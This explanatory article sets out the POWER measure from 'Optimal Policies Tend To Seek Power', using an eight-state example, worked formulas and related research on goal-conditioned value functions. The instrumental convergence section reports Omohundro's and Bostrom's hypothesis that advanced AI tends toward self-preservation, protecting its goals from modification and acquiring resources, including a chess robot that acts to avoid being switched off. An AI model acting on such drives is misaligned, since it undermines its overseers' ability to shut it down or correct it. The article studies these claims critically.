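# Measuring an agent's power by the value of states across many reward functions

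## States, reward functions and value

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error to collect reward. A designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the agent's environment, and the agent searches for behaviour that makes its total reward large. For a given reward function, the value of a state is roughly the reward an agent can expect to collect from there on. Some states seem to be good places to start from whatever the reward function, much as money is useful to people with very different plans. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have proposed measuring this general usefulness by averaging a state's value over many reward functions, and they treat the average as a formal measure of power.

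### An environment without a goal

The usual mathematical model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

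Textbooks normally include a reward function in the definition of a Markov decision process (MDP). Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, leave it out and call what remains a rewardless MDP. One of their examples is the video game Pac-Man with its usual dynamics but no score. Ghosts still kill the player and walls still block movement, but nothing in the model makes eating dots better than sitting in a corner. One can then ask how well an agent with either aim could do in the same maze.

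An agent's policy is a rule that fixes which action it takes in each state. The discount rate, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A reward that arrives after t steps is multiplied by γᵗ. At γ = 0.9 the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to 1/(1−γ) = 10. A reward of 1 at every step forever is therefore worth 10 to this agent, but it would be worth only 2 at γ = 0.5. As γ falls from near 1 to near 0, the agent goes from being far-sighted to giving little weight to anything beyond the next step.

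### A small example

Turner and colleagues work through an environment with eight states, which is small enough to check by hand. Each action in a given state has only one possible outcome, so a list of the possible moves describes the environment completely.

| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| Start | Left junction, right junction, terminal state |
| Left junction | Lower left, upper left |
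| Lower left | Lower left, upper left |
| Upper left | Lower left |
| Right junction | Lower right, upper right |
| Lower right | Lower right, upper right |
| Upper right | Upper right, lower right |
| Terminal state | Terminal state |

The two sides differ only in that the upper right state has a loop, an action that keeps the agent where it is, and the upper left state does not. The agent can therefore stay forever in either state on the right, but on the left it can stay only in the lower one and can be in the upper one at most every second step. Every action in the terminal state leads back to it, so the agent has no choice there. Models of this kind often use such a state to represent the agent's shutdown or destruction. The agent can't return to the start or cross from one side to the other, so its first choice is irreversible.

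### Value as visits multiplied by reward

Suppose an agent begins in some state s and follows a policy π. Its visit distribution is a list with one entry per state, which counts how often the agent will be there, with later visits discounted. For a state x the entry is

f(x) = P(s₀ = x) + γ P(s₁ = x) + γ² P(s₂ = x) + …

where P(sₜ = x) is the probability that the agent is in x after t steps. The name is slightly misleading, because the entries add up to 1/(1−γ) and not to 1 as they would in a probability distribution.

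An agent that starts in the lower left state can move in only two patterns. It can stay put, which at γ = 0.9 gives a visit distribution of 10 at lower left and 0 everywhere else. Or it can alternate between the two left-hand states. It is then at lower left on steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, which gives 1/(1−γ²), or about 5.26, for lower left and the remaining 4.74 for upper left.

The value of the policy is the expected discounted sum of the rewards along the way. One can add these rewards up step by step, or one can collect all the visits to the same state and multiply their discounted number by that state's reward. The total is the same:

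V(s) = f(x₁)R(x₁) + f(x₂)R(x₂) + …

with one term for each state in the environment. In the language of linear algebra, value is the product of the visit distribution and the reward vector, which is the reward function in the form of a list. The optimal value of s is the largest value that any policy achieves from s. (For every reward function at least one policy is optimal from all states at once, so the maximum is always attainable.)

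Writing value this way separates the environment from the goal. The visit distributions available from a state depend on the environment and the discount rate, while the reward vector contains everything about the goal, so changing the goal doesn't change which distributions are available. The set of available distributions also gives a first, crude indication of how much choice a state offers. In the example, there are eleven distinct patterns of movement from the start (four to the left, six to the right and one into the terminal state) and one from the terminal state.

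However, a raw count of the agent's options overstates its choice. From the lower right state, the agent can stay, move to the upper right state and stay there, or alternate between them. Alternating is never the uniquely best plan, because the agent does at least as well by staying in whichever state has more reward. Turner and colleagues call the visit distribution of such a plan dominated. On the left, alternating is sometimes the best plan, because the upper left state has no loop and the agent can't stay there.

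The optimal value of the lower left state depends heavily on the reward function. With γ = 0.9 again, if the reward is 1 in the upper left state and 0 in all others, staying put earns nothing and alternating earns 4.74, so the optimal value is 4.74. If the reward of 1 is in the lower left state instead, alternating earns 5.26 and staying earns 10, so the optimal value is 10. If it is in the terminal state, the optimal value is 0, because the agent cannot reach that state from the left-hand side.

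Even with a fixed goal, the best choice can depend on the discount rate, γ. If the reward is 1 at the left junction, 0.5 at the lower right state and 0 elsewhere, then going left from the start earns a single reward one step later, worth γ. Going right earns 0.5 on every step from the second onward, worth 0.5γ²/(1−γ) in total. Going left is better when γ is below two thirds, and going right is better when γ is above it. A state's value therefore depends on both the goal and the discount rate.

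A state's optimal value is an idealisation. It is the best that any agent could do from that state with perfect knowledge of the environment, which may be much better than a particular trained system would do. Turner and colleagues caution that most real tasks are partially observable, meaning the agent does not see the full state, and that learned policies are rarely optimal.

### Comparing states across goals

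States can be ranked by their optimal value under a given reward function, but a different reward function can reverse the ranking. Turner and colleagues give the example of a reward function that assigns 1 to both left-hand states and 0 to all others. The lower left state then has an optimal value of 1/(1−γ), and the lower right state has an optimal value of 0. If the rewards of the two sides are swapped, so are these values.

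Even so, most people who look at the moves will feel that the lower right state is in some sense the better position. An agent there can mirror every pattern of movement available at lower left, and it can also cross to the upper right state and stay. The option to stay matters for some goals. At γ = 0.9, an agent that starts at lower right and is rewarded only at upper right can collect 9, while an agent that starts at lower left and is rewarded only at upper left can collect 4.74. The question is whether a state's values under many different goals can be summarised in a number that measures how much an agent can do from there.

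Alignment researchers came to this question through a worry about how advanced AI would behave. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will exhibit certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include improving themselves, protecting themselves, protecting their goals from modification, and acquiring resources. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so almost any action that prevents this serves its goal. Space, time, matter and free energy would also help it, as they would help with almost any other goal. The argument applies even if a system's goal doesn't mention survival or resources.

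In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its standard name and formulation, the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental value is something worth having for the sake of something else. The thesis holds that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's categories are self-preservation, keeping the agent's goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition. The philosopher Gallow describes the resulting position as humble about a superintelligent agent's ends but not equally humble about its means.

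Several of Bostrom's qualifications concern the agent's situation. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence. The sea squirt larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. An agent that arrives after its competitors have secured all the available resources may have nothing left to acquire. How useful something is for many goals therefore depends on the agent's environment and its position in it, which is one reason it is natural to measure that usefulness as a function of states.

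Bostrom also infers, from the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents will pursue those things. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two claims, calling the first Goal Realization and the second Goal Pursuit. He observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. A high optimal value under many reward functions is evidence that a state would be useful, so it bears on Goal Realization. Goal Pursuit needs a further argument about how agents choose, which theorems about optimal policies are meant to provide.

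### Power as an ability

Omohundro and Bostrom both list instrumental goals, but a formal theory needs a single quantity that survival, money and computing hardware all tend to increase. The everyday word for that quantity is power. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, uses the word to state the hypothesis that most objectives are best optimised by gaining power and resources. This helps only if power has its own definition, and the mathematics used to define it draws on a long dispute in philosophy and social theory.

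According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), a central disagreement in that dispute is whether power means power over others or power to do things. The political scientist Robert Dahl held that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. Thomas Hobbes described a person's power as the present means to obtain some future apparent good, and later writers such as Hanna Pitkin and Peter Morriss also treat power as a capacity. On this dispositional view, an agent can have power without ever exercising it. *Power and Technology*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, includes an example from Faridun Sattarov's book, in which a literate person still has the ability to read while asleep.

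Turner and colleagues, citing Sattarov, adopt the dispositional view of power, which they state as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Optimal value suits this view rather well because, as a maximum over policies, it measures what the agent could achieve from a state, whether or not the agent ever does. A collection of reward functions represents the range of goals.

The choice of this view is open to dispute. Sattarov is a pluralist who thinks that different concepts of power capture different aspects of a complex phenomenon. The fear behind the instrumental convergence thesis is also largely about power over people, which a single-agent MDP does not represent because it treats everyone else as part of the transition function. Some theorists, including Steven Lukes in his later work, regard power over others as one kind of ability among many, in which case a good measure of ability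 would be a sensible place to begin. Pitkin and others think that ability and power over others are fundamentally different and that no single account should try to combine them.

*Power and luck* (2012) discusses the political theorist Keith Dowding's definition of power. Like the alignment researchers, Dowding treats power as a disposition and examines it by imagining changed preferences. He varies the preferences of all the other actors, to separate an actor's power from the luck of living among people who happen to want the same things, whereas the alignment researchers hold the surroundings fixed and vary the agent's own goal.

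Varying the agent's goal requires choosing which goals to include and how much weight to give each, and this choice can change the result. In the eight-state example, if all the weight is on the reward function that gives reward only in the terminal state, that state ranks highest, even though the agent has no choices left there.

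## What value functions for different goals have in common

A new goal can reverse the ranking of two states, but it leaves the agent with the same moves and the same dead ends, so its value functions for different goals should resemble each other in some respects. Reinforcement learning researchers studied these resemblances for a practical reason long before anyone connected them with power. An agent that has learned to reach one goal may have to start almost from scratch when the goal changes, unless it can reuse what the old and new value functions share.

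### Rooms, walls and doorways

*Composing Functions to Speed up Reinforcement Learning in a Changing World* (Drummond, 1998) studied a simulated robot that had to find its way through connected rooms to a goal. The robot got a reward only at the goal, so the value of a location fell exponentially with its distance from the goal. The value function had sharp drops at the walls, because the robot had to go through a doorway to reach the other side, and so one of two nearby points could be much further from the goal. The walls stay in place when the goal moves, so Drummond proposed reusing the pieces of the function between them.

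The system traced the drops with an edge-finding method from computer vision, cut the value function into one piece per room, and stored each piece with a small graph of the room's doorways. After the goal moved, it retrieved pieces that fitted the new situation, rotated and stretched them where necessary, and joined them at the doorways. Ordinary learning then corrected the result. Over nine floor plans, this was 60 to 100 times faster than two versions of Q-learning, a standard algorithm. The system could handle only rectangular rooms, and Drummond conceded that the speedup would have been smaller against a stronger algorithm.

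Foster and Dayan (2002), in *Structure in the Space of Value Functions*, looked for the same kind of structure without assuming anything about geometry. They used mazes in which any cell could be the goal, and measured a cell's value as the expected number of steps from it to the goal. They then fitted a statistical model to a collection of these value functions. The model divides the cells into a few fragments. Each cell belongs to the same fragment for every goal, but the typical value within a fragment depends on the goal. The model thus separates the environment's effect on value from the goal's effect.

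The fragments followed the walls and rooms, although the method had no map or coordinates. It also needed few goals. In a four-room maze with 256 cells, the value functions for 4 goals gave nearly the same fragments as those for all 256. The goals had to be spread out, since in a smaller maze two neighbouring goals gave a poorer division than two distant ones. Agents that received the fragments as extra information learned to reach new goals faster than agents with no fragments or randomly drawn ones. If two cells share a fragment, a learner can infer that their values will be similar for most goals, but not that those values will be high.

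Doorways are also useful because the paths to many goals run through them. *Q-Cut*, by Menache, Mannor and Shimkin, also from 2002, lets an agent find such bottlenecks from a record of its own moves. The algorithm draws a graph with states as nodes and observed moves as links. It picks a start and a target, then finds the set of links with the smallest total capacity whose removal would separate them. A link's capacity is the share of visits to a state after which the agent made that move. The algorithm scores a cut by multiplying the sizes of the two groups of states and dividing by the number of links between them, which favors cuts where few links join two large groups. A single door between two rooms of 50 cells scores 2,500, while cutting off one corner cell with two links scores about 50.

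The agent then learns a routine for reaching the bottleneck and can use it as a single action. In two-room mazes, this brought a clear improvement within two or three attempts and near-optimal behaviour within 20 to 30.

Turner and colleagues describe these bottlenecks as convergently instrumental. A doorway fits Bostrom's idea of something worth reaching for the sake of many different ends, but only for an agent whose goal is on the other side. Similarly, the algorithm of Menache and colleagues needs a start and a target before it can find a bottleneck.

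### From many value functions to one

All of this work concerned one kind of goal, reaching a place. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) proposed value functions as a general format for knowledge about the world. Its "general value function" has four ingredients: a policy, a reward function, a rule for when to stop counting rewards, and a final reward at that point. For example, if the reward is 1 per time step and the count stops when a proximity sensor passes a threshold, the value is the time left before the robot hits an obstacle.

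Horde consists of many independent learners called demons. Each demon estimates one general value function, and all learn in parallel from the same stream of experience. Prediction demons evaluate a given policy, while control demons learn a policy to maximise their own reward. In one experiment, a small wheeled robot spun at random for 100,000 steps of a tenth of a second each, or just under three hours, while eight control demons each learned to maximise the reading of a different sensor. When the researchers then gave each demon control of the robot in turn, all eight performed close to optimally. Training a single demon while the robot followed that demon's own policy took about 25,000 steps, so learning all eight goals together took about four times as long as learning one.

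Horde shows that an agent can use the same experience to estimate value for many reward functions at once. Averaging over reward functions requires such estimates. But each demon, the part of Horde that learns one value function, has its own weights and reward, so a new goal requires a new demon that learns from scratch.

*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced the collection of demons with one function, V(s, g), which estimates the optimal value of state s for goal g. Researchers now usually call this a goal-conditioned value function. Ordinary value functions already make use of the tendency for similar states to have similar values. If similar goals also give similar values, a single function can estimate values for a goal it has never trained on.

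Training starts from a table with one row for each state and one column for each goal. Each entry is the value of that state for that goal. If an environment has 100 states and any of them can be the goal, the table has 10,000 entries. Many are usually missing, since an agent encounters only some pairs of state and goal.

The next step is to factorise the table. The algorithm gives each state a vector φ of n numbers and each goal a vector ψ of n numbers, and adjusts them until the dot product of the two vectors comes close to the known entry:

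V(s, g) ≈ φ₁(s)ψ₁(g) + φ₂(s)ψ₂(g) + … + φₙ(s)ψₙ(g)

The number n is the rank of the factorisation. A rank-7 factorisation replaces the table's 10,000 entries with 1,400 numbers. This works only if the columns are similar enough that mixing the same seven patterns in different proportions approximately reproduces each one. The factorisation uses only the values, not what the states and goals look like.

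In the last step, two neural networks learn to produce the vectors. One takes a description of a state, such as an image of a grid, and predicts the state's vector. The other does the same for goals. The dot product of their outputs estimates a state's value for a goal that was not in the table. In a small grid world, this two-stage procedure was about ten times faster than training the whole system directly on the values.

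For a fixed policy, value is exactly the product of a visit distribution and a reward vector. Later techniques such as successor features and forward-backward representations build on this identity. But each column in Schaul and colleagues' table comes from a different optimal policy. No identity guarantees that a few numbers per state are enough to represent the values in the table, so they had to test this experimentally.

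### Tests on unseen goals

Schaul and colleagues scored the resulting behaviour on a scale from 0 for random moves to 1 (or 100%) for an optimal policy. In a grid with four rooms, a low rank was enough for optimal behaviour, although the errors in the values kept shrinking as the rank rose. An agent can tolerate fairly inaccurate values because it only has to know which neighbouring cell is better. At rank 3, one of the three numbers appeared to distinguish the inside of a room from its corners, and the other two together appeared to encode which room a cell was in.

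They then tested the networks on goals that were not used in training. In a one-room grid with deadly lava blocks, they used a random half of the cells as training goals and the other half as test goals. They chose rank 7, which was enough to score about 90% on the training goals, and the networks reached what the researchers considered a useful level on the new ones. A harder test used the four-room grid, with training goals in three rooms and test goals in the fourth. The networks scored 24% there, give or take 8 points, which is far from optimal, but they had never been trained on a goal in that room. Their training had included its cells as states, and because the state and goal networks shared some features, part of what they had learned about states in the fourth room carried over to goals there.

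In these experiments the researchers supplied the true values for training. The method still worked, though less precisely, when the values came from demons that had learned by experience. In a three-room grid, twelve demons supplied the table, and the mean squared error was 0.4 on 25 unseen goals, against 0.6 on the twelve known ones. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, where each goal was to eat a particular pellet, networks trained on 29 demons produced value functions for five other pellets that, judged by eye, looked much like those of demons trained for them. When training continued on the new goals, networks that had already learned other goals in the same environment did well after 1,000 samples, while networks that started from scratch needed 100,000.

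### Goal-conditioned learning in 2025 and 2026

These problems are simple by current standards, but the approach is still in use. *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026) still describes its value functions as counterparts of the 2015 approximators. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) also uses one network for states and actions and another for goals, and takes the distance between the two output vectors as the estimate. It trains the vectors directly from experience, without a table. The simulated robots received no demonstrations and no reward beyond reaching their assigned goals.

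Wang and colleagues increased the depth of the networks from the usual handful of layers to as many as 1,024. Compared with four-layer networks, deeper ones performed 2 to 5 times better on tasks with a robot arm and more than 50 times better on tasks with a humanoid body. In one maze, the four-layer network's values appeared to depend on straight-line distance from the goal, even with a wall in between, while the 64-layer network's values followed the layout of the maze. Depth also helped with unfamiliar combinations of start and goal. After training only on pairs at most 3 units apart, agents with 64-layer networks sometimes reached the most distant goal in a maze spanning 6 units, while those with four-layer networks reached only the nearest test goal, 4 units away.

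In much recent research, the agent learns "offline", from a fixed set of recordings, and can't try things out for itself. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) describes the objective as a policy that can reach any state from any other. The method in Jeon and Lee's *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) partly achieves this. On the five hardest long-distance tasks in the OGBench benchmark, its success rate averaged 64%, compared with 55% for the best earlier method. It steered a humanoid through a giant maze in 93% of attempts, but it succeeded in only 5% on the hardest cube-moving task, where an older method managed 15%. Agents can now learn to reach almost any point in a large maze, but they are much worse at putting objects into any requested arrangement.

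Jeon and Lee assume that every action has a single certain outcome. If the agent earns a reward of 1 on first reaching the goal and nothing else, the optimal value of a state is then γᵈ, where d is the smallest number of steps to the goal. (*Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) charges the agent 1 for every step away from the goal instead, so that value becomes roughly minus the distance.) A detour through a third state w can never be shorter than the shortest route, so d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g), or in terms of value

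V(s, g) ≥ V(s, w) × V(w, g)

Jeon and Lee use this relation to combine estimates for short routes into estimates for long ones. The relation connects the value functions for all goals and holds in every deterministic environment, including those where no state is better placed than any other.

### Regularities without favoured states

Turner and colleagues cite Drummond, Foster and Dayan, Sutton and colleagues, and Schaul and colleagues for the point that value functions contain important information about the environment. They also mention an earlier conjecture that a state's optimal value correlates strongly across reward functions. They go further and write that the regularities Schaul and colleagues' networks learned suggest that "some states are valuable for many different reward functions", that is, powerful.

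Value functions for different goals can have a lot in common. Consider a ring of eight identical cells in which the agent can stay where it is or move one cell in either direction. It earns 1 when it first reaches the goal, so a cell d steps from the goal has value γᵈ, where γ is the discount factor. With the goal in cell 1 and γ = 0.9, the values round the ring are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66, 0.73, 0.81 and 0.9. Moving the goal to another cell only shifts these numbers round the ring, so anyone who knows the value function for one goal can write down the other seven.

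The table of states against goals also factorises well. Each cell gets a vector made up of a constant that is the same for all cells and two coordinates that place the cell on a circle. With suitable scaling, the dot products of these vectors reproduce all 64 values with a typical error of about 0.02. Each row of the table contains the same eight numbers in a different order, so every cell has the same average value over the eight goals, about 0.82. Networks could therefore learn these regularities perfectly even though no cell leaves an agent better off, on average, than any other.

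The same is true if the single goal is replaced with IID rewards. Rotating any reward function by one cell gives another that is just as likely. An agent in cell 2 with the rotated rewards faces the same problem as an agent in cell 1 with the original ones. The two cells therefore have the same average optimal value, whatever the discount rate.

In a 3×3 grid, a cell's position matters. Suppose the agent can stay put or move to a horizontally or vertically adjacent cell, and each of the nine cells is equally likely to be the goal.

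| Cell | Average steps to the goal | Average value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Any cell of the eight-cell ring | 2 | 0.817 |
| Centre of the 3×3 grid | 1.33 | 0.871 |
| Middle of a side | 1.67 | 0.843 |
| Corner | 2 | 0.816 |

The centre is never more than two steps from the goal, while a corner can be four steps away. Compared with any corner, the centre is closer to four of the nine possible goals, equally close to another four, and further only from that corner itself. This is the sort of advantage Turner and colleagues have in mind.

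Such an advantage would appear as a difference between row averages, and a table can have strong regularities even when its row averages are all equal. The averages are easy to compute from a factorised table, because a state's average value is the dot product of its vector with the mean of all the goal vectors. On the ring, the two circle coordinates cancel out in that mean and leave only the constant, so every cell has the same average value. In the four-room grid of Schaul and colleagues, the number that seemed to separate the inside of a room from its corners may well reflect a real difference in average value. That would support the conclusion of Turner and colleagues for that environment, but Schaul and colleagues recognised the pattern from a picture and did not report averages. Turner and colleagues draw their conclusion only in passing, in their survey of related work, and none of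 their theorems depends on it.

### Why the policy has to adapt to the goal

Even in the grid, the differences between cells disappear if the agent behaves in the same way whatever its goal is. Suppose it has settled on a policy before anyone draws the reward function, and that the rewards are IID with mean μ. Its value from a state s is the visit distribution f multiplied by the rewards, and f stays the same when the rewards change. Averaging over reward functions therefore just replaces each reward with μ:

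average V(s) = μ × (f(x₁) + f(x₂) + …) = μ/(1−γ)

The last step holds because the entries of every visit distribution add up to 1/(1−γ). The result therefore doesn't depend on the starting state. With rewards uniform between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the average is 0.5 × 10 = 5 from any state of any environment. In the eight-state example, an agent that starts at lower left and always alternates between the two left-hand states averages 5.26 × 0.5 + 4.74 × 0.5 = 5, and so does an agent stuck in the terminal state.

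The derivation holds whenever the rewards of different states have the same mean, even if they aren't independent, so the result also covers a goal placed at random in the 3×3 grid. Suppose the agent collects 1 on every step it spends at the goal. Each cell's reward then has a mean of 1/9, and an agent that always walks to the centre and stays there averages 10/9, or about 1.11, whichever cell it starts in. An agent that walks to the goal and stays there averages 8.71 when it starts in the centre, 8.43 from the middle of a side and 8.16 from a corner. Starting in the centre is therefore an advantage only to an agent that changes its route to suit the goal.

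Not every set of value functions shows how useful a state is in general. If many of Horde's prediction demons evaluated the same policy under different random rewards, the average of their values would tend to the same number in every state. With control demons, the average could differ between states, because each demon has the best policy for its own reward.

An optimal policy does at least as well as any fixed policy under every reward function, so a state's average optimal value is at least μ/(1−γ). In a terminal state, the average equals this minimum because all policies visit the same states. In other states, any excess over this minimum is what the agent gains from being able to choose its behaviour after learning the goal.

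## Average optimal value and the POWER measure

An agent that can adapt its behaviour to its goal does better than one that can't, and how much better depends on where it starts. Turner and colleagues turn this into a measure of power. They first average a state's optimal value over a distribution D of reward functions, which gives the state's average optimal value:

average V*(s) = E[V*(s)] = E[max over f of (f(x₁)R(x₁) + f(x₂)R(x₂) + …)]

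Here E is the average over reward functions R drawn from D, and the maximum is over all visit distributions f that the agent can produce from s. The maximum is inside the average because the agent chooses its policy after it learns its reward function. The only condition on D is that rewards stay within fixed bounds, so that the average exists.

On AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI risk research, Turner defended the underlying view of power as an ability. He pointed in part to the French word *pouvoir*, which is both the verb "to be able to" and the noun "power".

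### Averages in the eight-state example

Suppose the rewards are IID and uniform between 0 and 1, so each has an average of 1/2. The terminal state then has the lowest possible average optimal value, 1/2 × 1/(1−γ), or 5 at γ = 0.9.

From the lower right state, the agent receives the current reward once and can then settle in whichever of the two right-hand states has the higher reward. It therefore gets the larger of two random draws at every later step. The probability that both draws fall below x is x², so the larger one averages 2/3. In general, the largest of k uniform draws averages k/(k+1). The average optimal value is 1/2 + 2/3 × γ/(1−γ), which is 6.5 at γ = 0.9.

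The lower left state comes out between the two, at 5.79, because the upper left state has no loop.

### From average optimal value to POWER

The order of these three numbers agrees with intuition, but Turner and colleagues find two faults in average optimal value as a measure of power.

One problem with average optimal value is that it includes the reward of the agent's current state, which the agent cannot control. With IID rewards, this adds 1/2 to the value of every state and does not change their ranking. With other distributions, the measure can be misleading. If the start state has reward 1 and every other state has reward 0, the start state has an optimal value of 1 and every other state has 0, even though an agent at the start must leave immediately and can never return.

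The other fault of average optimal value is that it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The lower right state scores 6.5 at γ = 0.9, 66.5 at 0.99 and 666.5 at 0.999. The terminal state rises from 5 to 50 to 500 over the same discount rates, though the agent is equally helpless there at all of them.

Both repairs are simple. Subtracting R(s) removes the credit for the current state. The remaining rewards arrive with weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1−γ), and dividing by that sum keeps the result finite. The outcome is the measure that Turner and colleagues write in capitals:

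POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

The weights on future rewards are now 1−γ for the next step, (1−γ)γ for the one after, and so on, and they add up to 1. POWER is a weighted average of the rewards an agent acting optimally will collect from the next step on, averaged again over its possible goals, so it is on the same scale as the rewards.

The lower left state shows how the formula works. Let L be the reward of the lower left state and U that of the upper left. After the subtraction and rescaling, an agent that stays put earns L, and an agent that alternates earns (U + γL)/(1+γ). Staying is better when L is larger and alternating is better when U is larger, so in either case the best result is

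(the larger of L and U + γL)/(1+γ), where γL is added to whichever is larger.

The larger of the two averages 2/3 and L averages 1/2, so the POWER of the state is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ).

| State | POWER | At γ = 0.5 | At γ = 0.9 | As γ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal state | 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Lower left | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ) | 0.611 | 0.588 | 0.583 |
| Lower right | 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

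POWER can rise or fall as an agent becomes more far-sighted, depending on the state. At the start state it rises with γ, from 0.75 to about 0.81, because a short-sighted agent picks the best of three neighbouring states, while a far-sighted one picks among all the places where it could end up. At lower left, POWER falls as γ rises. An agent that cares only about the next step can pick the better of two rewards there, but a far-sighted one is limited by the missing loop at upper left for the rest of time.

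The discount rate can also change which of two states has more POWER. Suppose state A leads directly to a choice of two end states, and state B leads to a one-step corridor, followed by a choice of three end states. A's POWER is 2/3 at every discount rate. B's is 1/2 + γ/4, because the agent has no choice at the first step. The agent therefore has more POWER at A when γ is below 2/3 and more at B when γ is above 2/3, so which position is more powerful depends on how far ahead the agent looks.

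### How POWER behaves in general

Turner and colleagues prove that POWER is Lipschitz continuous in γ from 0 to 1. For a given environment and given bounds on the rewards, there is a constant K such that changing γ by ε changes POWER by at most Kε. This holds because the value of any policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The denominator can go to zero at γ = 1, but no faster than 1−γ does, and the rescaling in POWER's definition cancels that factor.

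POWER extends continuously to γ = 0 and γ = 1, where its formula is undefined. At γ = 0 it is the expected reward of the best next move, and at γ = 1 it is the best long-run average reward. Because POWER is continuous, a state with strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1 also has more at all discount rates close enough to 1. Results for γ = 1, which is often easier to analyse, therefore carry over to very far-sighted agents.

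A second result is that no state's POWER exceeds the expected value of the largest reward anywhere in the environment, since no policy can do better than collect that reward at every step. A state reaches this upper bound if the agent can get from it to any state in one step, with certainty, and stay there. In the example, with eight states and uniform rewards, the upper bound is 8/9, or about 0.889. The lower bound is 1/2, which is what an agent gets when it has no choices.

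The third result concerns moves that the agent can undo. If the agent can move between two states in either direction in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between b and c, the states' POWER differs by at most (c−b)(1−γ). For rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99. The bound holds because an agent in the worse state can spend one step moving to the better one and then do whatever it would have done there, losing at most one step's worth of reward.

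This greatly limits which positions can differ much in POWER. In the 3×3 grid, the centre and a corner are two reversible steps apart, so their POWER can differ by at most 0.2 at γ = 0.9 and 0.02 at γ = 0.99. For a very far-sighted agent, all nine cells have almost equal POWER. The differences that remain are between positions the agent can't move between freely, such as the left-hand side, the right-hand side and the terminal state of the small example. On this measure, someone who has lost his savings but can earn them back within a short part of his planning horizon has lost almost nothing.

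Half of the same argument works for one-way moves. If the agent can get from s to s′ in one step with certainty, then

POWER(s) ≥ (1−γ)b + γ × POWER(s′)

because going to s′ is one of the things the agent can do from s. With rewards between 0 and 1, no such move can raise POWER by more than 1−γ. A gain spread over many steps can be larger (fifty steps at γ = 0.99 could add up to about 0.4), but a far-sighted agent can't gain much POWER quickly. It already had the POWER when it had the opportunity. It can, however, lose a great deal in a single step by walking into the terminal state.

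This sits oddly with the phrase "power-seeking", which suggests accumulation. Turner and colleagues treat the term as relative. An action counts as seeking more POWER than another if the states it leads to have at least as much POWER on average, even if both actions leave the agent with less than before. In this sense staying alive is power-seeking compared with dying. (Whether such actions also tend to be optimal is a different question, and the definition doesn't settle it.)

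### Which distribution of goals?

All the numbers so far assume uniform IID rewards, but the definition does not require them. Even if rewards stay IID, the shape of the distribution changes how much extra options are worth. With uniform rewards, a choice among ten end states scores 0.909 and a single end state scores 0.5, a ratio of less than two. If each state instead has a reward of 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0, the scores are 0.096 and 0.01, a ratio of nearly ten. The choice among ten states ranks higher under both distributions, but a statement such as "this state has twice the POWER of that one" depends on the distribution.

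Without IID rewards, the order of the states by POWER can also change. If the distribution puts all its probability on the reward function that gives 1 in the terminal state and 0 elsewhere, that state has a POWER of 1, the largest possible, and both lower states have 0. Turner and colleagues raise this case and ask in what sense the terminal state can still have less POWER than the lower right one.

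Two states' POWER can be compared across many distributions over reward functions instead of just one. Starting from any distribution, one reassigns the rewards to different states in every possible way. The resulting collection of distributions is called the original distribution's orbit. One then counts how many distributions in the orbit give the first state more POWER and how many give the second state more. The first state has more POWER "for most distributions" if its count is at least as high as the second's for every starting distribution.

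The counts for three orbits in the eight-state example are as follows, with ties left out.

| Rewards | Members of the orbit | Lower right against terminal state | Lower right against lower left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in one state, 0 elsewhere | 8 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 2 |
| 1 in two states, 0 elsewhere | 28 | 11 to 5 | 11 to 9 |
| IID uniform | 1 | 1 to 0 | 1 to 0 |

The reward function that favours the terminal state is in the first row, where it is outnumbered by the two that each favour one of the right-hand states. The last orbit has only one member because reassigning IID rewards to different states doesn't change their distribution. For IID rewards, "most distributions" therefore means that single distribution.

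### Why the state with more options can't lose

Proposition 6.6 in Turner and colleagues' paper applies when swapping some pairs of states turns every undominated visit distribution available from s′ into one available from s. In every orbit, and at any discount rate, s then has more POWER than s′ at least as often as s′ has more than s. If s also has an undominated visit distribution left over, s has more POWER more often than s′ does in at least some orbits.

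In the example, s is the lower right state and s′ is the lower left. The swap exchanges lower left with lower right and upper left with upper right, and leaves the other four states unchanged. It turns both patterns of movement available from lower left into patterns available from lower right. Lower right also has one pattern that matches none from lower left, which is moving to the upper right state and staying there.

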